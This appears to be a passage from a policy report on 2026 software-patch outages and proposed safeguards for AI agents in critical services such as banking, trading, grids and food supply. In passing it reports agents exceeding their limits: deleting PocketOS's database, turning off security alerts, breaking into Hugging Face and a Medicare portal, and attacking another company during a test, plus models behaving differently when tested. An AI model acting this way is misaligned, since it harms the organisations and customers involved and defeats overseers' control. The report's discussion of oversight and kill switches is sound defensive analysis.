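Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. This supports the Washington Sun's account but may not be independent of it, since Warner's office could have learned of the patches from the same talks.

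Government officials said, with varying confidence, that the outages were not a coordinated cyberattack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on November 17 that he was "98 percent" certain there had been no cyberattack, and blamed new technology running on very old computer systems. At a House hearing the next day, security officials attributed the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching, according to *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

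At the same hearing, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said there was no indication so far that the outages were related. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) also quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. Both could be right, because several organisations hurrying to install patches in the same week might each break their own systems in different ways. The outages would then coincide because people were acting under the same pressure, without a shared fault or a failure spreading between organisations.

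### How far the explanation reaches

Hurried patching probably explains the NSA and bank outages, but the evidence is mainly second-hand accounts of private talks. It explains the Microsoft and FAA outages less well. Microsoft introduced its defect in July, so a rush to install patches in November could not have caused it, although the planned maintenance that reduced Microsoft's capacity may have included patching. The FAA was replacing old equipment, which is risky but is not an emergency security fix.

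Coincidence may also have played a part. If large outages are independent and normally average one a week, five or more would fall in the same week about once every five years. The real rate is unknown, and journalists probably paid more attention to later outages because of the first ones.

Some people suspected a rogue AI. On November 17, a Fortune headline said the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". The idea seemed plausible after agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal that summer, but neither Microsoft's report nor the FAA's explanation involves a rogue agent, and as of November 18 no affected organisation had called its outage an attack. The case against an attack is weaker for the banks and the NSA, since neither appears to have published a technical account that outsiders could check.

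Another Fortune headline that day compared the outages to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic. The comparison is understandable, because overloaded servers and networks look much the same wherever the traffic comes from, but at Microsoft and the FAA it came from their own equipment.

Later inquiries have added little about the banks and the NSA. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, asked lenders about the effects of the outages, according to an unnamed source cited by The Straits Times. In early December, Leiserson (2026) cited a recent technology outage in testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, and urged Congress to strengthen the country's defences. A House subcommittee will hold a hearing, *Not If, But When*, on December 10. The House Homeland Security Committee's page *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure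 Protection* lists "Major IT Failures" among its subjects.

### When fixes arrive faster than tests

If the account given to Congress is right, AI helped to destabilise banks and a spy agency by finding flaws that led people to change their systems in a hurry, even though it had no operational access to the systems that failed.

The number of fixes has jumped. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Stanciuc. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

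Suppose one engineer has 160 hours a month to test Microsoft's patches. The engineer can spend 56 minutes on each patch if there are 170, but only seven if there are 1,400, so more faults will probably get through. The table uses invented failure rates to show how this could affect the risk of an outage.

| Patches in a month | Chance that each causes an outage | Chance of at least one outage |
|---|---|---|
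| 170 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,400 | 1 in 10,000 | 13% |
| 1,400 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |

Patches that are harmless alone can also cause trouble together. There are about 14,000 possible pairs among 170 patches and about 980,000 among 1,400. These figures exaggerate the burden on a typical company, which does not use all of Microsoft's products and receives many fixes in bundles. But they show why hiring eight times as many testers might not be enough.

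Emergency patches are especially risky because they often change basic components that many other programs need. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that organisations install them within hours, often without full testing. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Fortune that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. In that case, human approval is weak supervision even if the person reads every request carefully.

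In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing computers that were not designed for today's threats. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports similar warnings from former security officials, who said that pressure to fix flaws quickly could cause more downtime if people were not careful.

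In August 2026, three months before the outages, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned finance ministers that faster patching could create new problems if testing and recovery did not keep up. He was also concerned that financial firms relied on so few outside suppliers, according to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026).

### The danger of waiting

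Slower patching also has risks. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, but many organisations had not installed the patch two months later, when the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, and led them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. That was probably worse for patients than a few hours of downtime to install the patch would have been.

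Waiting to install a patch may be more dangerous now than it was in 2017. Attackers can study a published patch to work out which flaw it fixes, and AI helps them do this faster. A bad patch can also be easier to deal with than an attack, because the organisation usually knows what it changed and can often undo it, whereas an intruder may steal data and stay hidden for months.

Most flaws, however, never lead to a known attack. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 software flaws in the first ten and a half months of 2026, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or about one in 73, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. A company that could identify the dangerous flaws could patch those at once and take the time to test its other patches properly. It can't identify them perfectly, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers may use other flaws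 later. But a flaw in a system that faces the internet should usually be fixed sooner than one in a system that intruders can hardly reach.

Installing a patch on a few machines first would also help. This works well against faults that appear at once, like CrowdStrike's, and delays the patch only briefly on the other machines. It would have been much less likely to catch Microsoft's July defect, which stayed hidden for months until the servers were under unusual load. To find a fault like that, engineers need to test under heavy load with some servers missing, on the same equipment that customers use. Such tests take time, although AI could help to write and run them.

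The pressure may ease once organisations have fixed the flaws in their older software. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, expects the number of flaws discovered to peak and then fall. He compares the present disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, expects the race between attackers and defenders to continue as models improve. Steinhauer's view is reasonable for old code, which contains a limited number of flaws. But better models can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and companies keep writing new code, so several more waves of urgent patches seem likely before the number of discoveries levels off.

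## Limits and safeguards proposed for agents in critical services

An AI agent chooses its actions while it runs, so engineers cannot test them all beforehand as they can a software patch. During 2026, cyber agencies, financial regulators and researchers proposed ways to limit what agents can do in critical services. Most of these proposals are advice, and most of the binding laws date from before companies began to use agents.

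### Advice from six cyber agencies

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They sort the dangers into five kinds and illustrate them with invented scenarios. Each scenario roughly parallels a real incident, although the Amazon incident did not involve an AI agent.

| Kind of risk | Example from the agencies | Similar real case |
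|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments | The key that let an agent delete PocketOS's database |
| Design and configuration | A system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can use an outdated approval | The outdated check that helped to empty Amazon's address record |
| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts | The OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts |
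| Structure | Agents accept one another's false outputs as true | The false belief about scoring that spread before the Hugging Face attack |
| Accountability | Scattered records hide which of several agents caused a wrong payment | The Medicare breach, which OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find |

The agencies advise companies to give each agent only the access its task requires, with keys that expire when the task is done. The system should recheck permission at every request, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions or edit the logs of their actions. A person should approve any action that is hard to undo, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

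These measures would probably have saved PocketOS's database, but they would not have kept the Medicare agent out of the portal.

The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would rule out most uses that could cause a widespread loss of services, but the advice is not binding, and each company must decide what counts as low-risk. Scheduling one car charger or ordering milk for one shop looks low-risk, but running ten thousand copies of the same program may not be, and a company assessing its own agent may not know how many others are running.

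Another suggestion is to have a second agent check the first one's work. This adds much less protection if both tend to miss the same things, as agents running on the same model probably would. Anthropic's office shop had this problem with its manager agent.

### Agents that cross company boundaries

A company can follow all of this advice and still have trouble with other companies' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, studied this problem for Australia's industry department. They distinguish three tiers by how much common governance the agents share. Applied to food, the tiers might look like this:

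| Tier | Example | Who can correct a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A supermarket runs all the agents that order for its shops | The supermarket |
| Federated governance | Agents from supermarkets, wholesalers and dairies trade on a platform with agreed rules | Each company for its own agents, and the platform for the shared rules |
| Open environment | A supermarket's agent buys from unknown agents on the internet | No central authority |

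The beer game shows the difference between the first two tiers. A factory that receives erratic orders cannot retrain the shop's agent, but the companies could agree to share sales data, and sharing it cut costs in the experiment.

The study makes no policy recommendations. For each risk, it identifies who, if anyone, is in a position to act, which should help governments decide where to step in. Reid and colleagues also warn that some methods of overseeing agents rely on features of current models that may not last.

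The boundaries between tiers can fail, however. OpenAI governed all the agents in its cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them still attacked another company. An owner therefore has to consider everything its agents might reach, as well as the systems it intends them to use.

### Stops for trading agents

In *Agents of change*, a June 30 speech, Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England suggested exploring market-wide safeguards for AI agents, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which shut a program down at once. The safeguards would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. She presented this as a subject for research with simulated markets, not as a proposed rule.

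Even so, Seers (2026) reported the speech as a possible change of approach, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. That spring, its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* had still described those rules as flexible and effective.

Since 2018, EU rules that Britain kept after Brexit have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall argued in 2024 that trading algorithms also need internal stop limits, and that a manager who uses an algorithm is responsible for what it does. But a firm has little reason to use its kill switch if its own agent seems to be trading sensibly, even when many similar agents are together causing a crash.

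A market-wide stop could deal with that, but its effect depends heavily on whether it stops everyone or only the agents. Suppose investors want to sell 1,000 shares and buy 800, with agents accounting for 700 on each side. There are buyers for 80% of the shares on sale. If the exchange stops only the agents, 300 shares remain on sale with buyers for only 100, or a third. The price could then fall faster.

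Stopping the agents would have helped in Wang and Saxena's simulation, because a fake headline made all of them sell. A regulator would therefore need to know what agents are doing before deciding to stop them. Pausing all trading does not require this knowledge, and the existing pauses worked in March 2020. However, the pause for single shares never started in the simulation runs with the fake headline. Regulators should probably first check whether the current pauses would start soon enough in a market full of agents.

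### Laws that already apply

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules for AI in critical infrastructure. They cover AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must design such a system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it in a safe state. Companies that use it must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

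The Act also requires developers to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, whereas OpenAI took twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach. However, a blackout that operators fix the same day might not count as irreversible, and the list of covered services leaves out food distribution and share trading. It is also unclear whether an agent that schedules power stations to save money would count as a safety component.

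The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to test their computer systems, report major incidents and plan how they would leave an important supplier. EU authorities can also inspect the most critical suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

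Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regime covers a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. In April 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies before the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

In the US, NERC's standards require certified operators in the control rooms of the main grid. They also require power companies to restrict access to important computers and control changes to them. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards do not cover most local power lines, and they do not appear to include rules written for AI agents. A certified operator would still be on duty if an agent switched lines, but it is unclear how closely the operator would have to check each action.

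Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, identify a more general weakness in the law, which usually holds people responsible for an activity on the assumption that they know its risks and can control them. A bank that uses an agent sets the goal, but the agent decides how to reach it. The developer knows some of the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know about those weaknesses.

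Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but give its suppliers a share of the responsibility, depending on what each knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would increase the responsibility of suppliers like Microsoft, so it does not obviously favour the funder.

### The case for acting early

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research organisation, argues that safeguards will become much more expensive once companies have built their operations around AI. It compares the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the current boom in AI spending is large enough to pay for better protection. The paper is aimed mainly at American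 governments and businesses, which don't have to follow it.

The argument about timing is most convincing for safeguards that are hard to rebuild, such as staff who can run a service by hand, because keeping them is cheaper than replacing them ten years later. The argument is weaker for detailed rules on agent design, which could be out of date within a year.

They also point out that AI depends on the same infrastructure it helps to run. A grid company that relied on an agent to restore power could lose access to it if the blackout also took down the data centre running the agent or the phone network connecting to it. The company's fallback would have to work without either.

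### What carries over from 2008 and COVID-19

The reforms after 2008 are the best-tested safeguards available for comparison. According to investingLive (2026), Breeden attributes much of the financial system's resilience through the pandemic, wars and energy crises to the extra capital and easily sold assets that banks now hold. In November 2026 the Bank of England found that stress in some markets had barely spread to others, and that the British financial system had been resilient. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because central banks also intervened heavily in March 2020.

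The nearest equivalent to capital for an agent is a limit on how much it can spend, order or switch. Experiments give some support for such limits. A spending cap cut one model's costs in the beer game, and loss limits outside the models prevented the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

But unlike capital, which can absorb a loss whatever its cause, a limit restrains only the actions its designers thought of. A spending cap would not have protected PocketOS's database. Limits on individual agents also do little to control their total effect. If the agents of 300 shops may each order up to 50% more than last week, their wholesaler could face 50% more orders without any agent breaking its limit.

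A limit meant to prevent an agent's mistakes can also stop it from containing a failure. Disconnecting enough customers in Ohio could have contained the 2003 blackout, but a cautious engineer might well forbid an agent to do that. Bank regulators have a similar problem, because a bank that is afraid to use its capital in a crisis may stop lending instead. In July 2026 the Bank of England proposed making it easier for banks to run down their capital after a crisis, Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. An authorised person similarly needs a quick way to raise a grid agent's limit.

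The pressure to reduce buffers also returns when things go well. In December 2025 the Bank of England announced the first cut in capital requirements for British banks since the 2008 crisis, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. The aim was to make it easier for banks to lend to households and businesses (BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*). The cut may be sensible, since holding unused capital is costly. But a company that has run agents for five years without an accident will face the same temptation to loosen their limits, and its record may be weak evidence of how likely rare failures are.

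Strict rules can also move risk elsewhere. Breeden warned that since 2008 some financial risk has shifted to firms that regulators watch less closely. If regulators restricted agents only at banks, investors could still use them through hedge funds or online brokers.

#### Stress tests and joint exercises

The closest equivalent to a bank stress test for agents is an exercise in which several firms' systems respond to the same emergency and to one another. The Bank of England already runs exercises in which financial firms learn of each other's actions over several rounds. It is also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, according to a letter quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

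Such exercises could reveal problems that no single firm can see. In the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the advisory group on AI in finance distinguished between outages, which can spread within minutes, and shared errors, which may build up slowly and become visible only when someone compares firms. They also suggested standard reports of AI incidents, so that firms could learn from one another's failures.

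Agents are harder to test than banks' loans. A supplier can change a model at short notice, and earlier test results may then no longer apply. Some models also behave differently when tested. The same agent may make different choices in identical conditions, as it did in the beer game, so one successful exercise proves little. If an agent fails in one emergency out of 100, 30 independent tests have only a 26% chance of catching the failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 tests. A computer can run 300 simulations overnight, but an exercise involving staff from a dozen companies might happen once a year.

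#### Stockpiles and manual fallback

Large grain stocks helped to stop export bans from spreading in 2020. Staff who can run a service manually protect it in a similar way, but their skills fade without practice. Polish doctors' detection rates dropped after they began using AI, which suggests that this could happen within months.

Companies can slow the loss of staff skills by having people regularly do the work without the agent. One day a month would take about 5% of their working time and be much less expensive than keeping a second full team. The practice also needs to include difficult cases, because an agent is most likely to leave those to people.

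A fallback will often be slower than the normal system, as United Natural Foods found when it processed orders by hand. Companies therefore need to decide in advance whom to serve first. The Co-op gave priority to remote shops in 2025, and a grid company might do the same for hospitals.

One firm can also provide a fallback for another. Breeden cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022 and set up a network of bank branches that could operate during blackouts and provide basic services to other banks' customers. She asked whether British financial firms need something similar, or a way to rebuild their main systems from scratch. Either would help after an agent's mistake as well as a cyberattack.

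#### Spare suppliers and varied models

A company could keep a second AI model from another provider ready. This would protect it against an outage at the first provider, but less well against bad decisions, because models from competing companies often make similar choices. Members of the Bank of England's advisory group also noted that firms' systems can fail in similar ways even when they use different models (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, February edition, 2026).

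The second provider may also lack room for new customers. Suppose one company runs 60% of the agents in an industry and two others run 20% each. If the largest fails and its customers divide equally between the other two, each will need two and a half times its usual computing capacity. In June the advisory group found few alternatives for either models or computing power.

A simple program that follows fixed rules may be a better backup than another advanced model. It needs little computing power and is less likely to repeat the mistakes of the model it replaces. EDF's crude Saturday model helped during lockdown for much the same reason.

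### Stopping an agent without stopping the service

A kill switch can cause the loss of service it is meant to prevent. Some members of the advisory group worried in February that switching off one system could block payments across the financial system. Financial Institutions News' *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* (2026) reports that the US had recently cut Britain off from the most advanced Claude models, and calls this a regulatory kill switch. A British company that relied on those models would have lost them even if its own agents were working well.

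The AI Act's requirement that a system halt in a safe state is therefore important, but what is safe depends on the agent's job.

| Agent's job | What could happen if it just stopped | A safer way to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering food for shops | Shops receive no deliveries | Repeat last week's orders |
| Trading shares | The firm holds risky positions that nobody is managing | Cancel open orders and hand the positions to a trader |
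| Running a grid battery | The battery keeps discharging until it is empty | Switch to a simple automatic controller |
| Approving card payments | Shops cannot accept cards | Approve small payments by fixed rules |

Card networks can already approve some payments by preset rules when a customer's bank is unavailable. The bank may lose some money to fraud, but people can still buy food.

Someone also has to know when to use the switch. In 2012, Knight Capital had no plan for identifying, diagnosing and containing failures. The advisory group proposed that firms work out in advance what kinds of failure could occur, what signs would reveal each one, how much evidence they need to diagnose it, and which controls would contain it.

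### When approval costs more than it saves

Breeden thinks it is "unlikely to be realistic" for people to approve everything an agent does. Approval can also make a service less safe if the delay lets a fault grow. In April 2025, Spain's grid operators switched voltage equipment by hand and ran out of time.

Suppose an agent repairs 200 faults a year in a payment network, and each minute of a fault costs $1,000. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each repair, the delays cost $2 million a year. If the agent proposes two harmful repairs a year and the person catches one of them, approval is worthwhile only if a harmful repair costs more than $2 million. Restarting a server is unlikely to do that much damage, but deleting customers' records could.

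This supports the cyber agencies' advice to classify actions by their likely harm and by how easily people can reverse them. A company can also make more actions reversible. Railway, for example, now delays deletions so that customers have time to undo a mistake without having to approve every deletion. Where a delay is impossible, as with a grid battery, engineers have to set the agent's limits beforehand.
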